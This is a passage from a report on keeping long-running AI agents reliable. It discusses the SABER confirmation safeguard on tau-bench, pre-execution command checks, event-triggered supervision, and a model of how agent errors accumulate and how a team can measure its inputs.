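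*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such state-changing actions matter in τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. These actions, such as cancelling a booking, made up only 14–18% of steps. The researchers compared each run with a successful one and counted its extra or missing actions. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds of success by 96%, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 4%. Each extra or missing action of another kind, such as looking up a flight, cut the odds by 19%, which turns a 50% chance into 45%.

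Part of this contrast comes from how τ-bench grades runs. It largely compares the final database with the expected one, so an extra cancellation usually causes failure and an extra search doesn't. Real work often has a similar asymmetry, but a wrong search result can also lead to a wrong cancellation later. Counting actions attributes that failure to the cancellation, even though it began with the search.

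The researchers' safeguard, SABER, reminds the agent of the rules before each state-changing action, asks the user to confirm the action, and trims old conversation. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, it raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate from 58.5% to 78.2%. Confirmations and reminders each contributed about 10 points. On the corrected shop tasks, using either one alone worked slightly better than using both, and the full system lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by 1.3 points.

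A language model played the customer and gave the confirmations, and people may approve requests less carefully. The study also did not compare SABER with the same number of confirmations at other steps, so it doesn't directly test whether checks work better when concentrated on state-changing actions.

The model supports concentrating checks on steps that make permanent changes, because later checks can't reduce the number of errors those steps leave. Suppose 160 of the 1,000 steps make permanent changes, and 1% of those are wrong. Without checks beforehand, 1.6 permanent errors occur on average. Checking each of these steps before it takes effect, with a catch rate of 60%, leaves 0.64. Keeping the average to 0.1 requires a catch rate of 94%. Like invisible defects, permanent errors increase with the length of the run.

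Simple programs can reach that level for some errors. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) checked shell commands before they ran, catching 95.8% of invalid ones and wrongly flagging 10.0% of valid ones. But this check would pass a valid command that deletes the wrong file. Althoubi also found that the form of an action can determine whether its errors are silent. When a file had shifted by one line, edits addressed by line number corrupted it 99.1% of the time, while search-and-replace edits failed visibly.

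For reversible steps, timing checks by events instead of step counts can also help. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) called in a stronger model either every few steps or when small detectors indicated that the agent was stuck or had reached a milestone. The detectors raised success from 52.5% to 58.8% on web tasks, at a slightly lower cost, and from 55.1% to 58.2% on desktop tasks.

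### What a team would have to measure

The inputs do not matter equally. The table starts with the basic model at k = 50 and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Defects after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Half as many new defects (e = 0.005) | 0.17 |
| Twice as many checks (k = 25) | 0.17 |
| Better checks (c = 0.8) | 0.13 |
| Worse checks (c = 0.3) | 1.2 |
| 5% of defects invisible | 0.82 |
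| Each check adds 0.05 defects | 0.42 |
| Each defect causes 0.01 others per step | 0.75 |
| Each defect causes 0.02 others per step | 15 |

Halving the error rate has the same effect as doubling the number of checks. The share of invisible defects matters more on long runs, and even a 5% share more than doubles the final number of defects here. The rate at which defects cause others matters most when the checking interval is near its limit. At r = 0.02, that limit is 46 steps, so an interval of 50 is slightly too long.

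The entry rate is the easiest input to estimate. Once the stock of defects has settled, repairs happen as fast as new defects enter, so a team can divide the number of repairs by the number of steps. This estimate leaves out invisible defects and doesn't measure c. The team can measure g by running its checks on work known to be correct and counting the defects they introduce. It can measure r by planting a defect in one copy of a run and comparing later errors with those in an unchanged copy, much as Pan and colleagues compared two starting points.

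Finding defects that are invisible to the usual checks requires a more thorough audit of a random sample of work after those checks. The auditor needs a source of evidence that the checks did not use, such as a reference model or an outside expert. If an average of 0.33 defects remain per run, auditing 30 runs should reveal about 10. Comparing runs of different lengths also helps reveal invisible defects. In the basic model, runs of 500 and 1,000 steps end with the same average number of defects, but if 20% of defects are invisible, the averages are 1.3 for 500 steps and 2.3 for 1,000.
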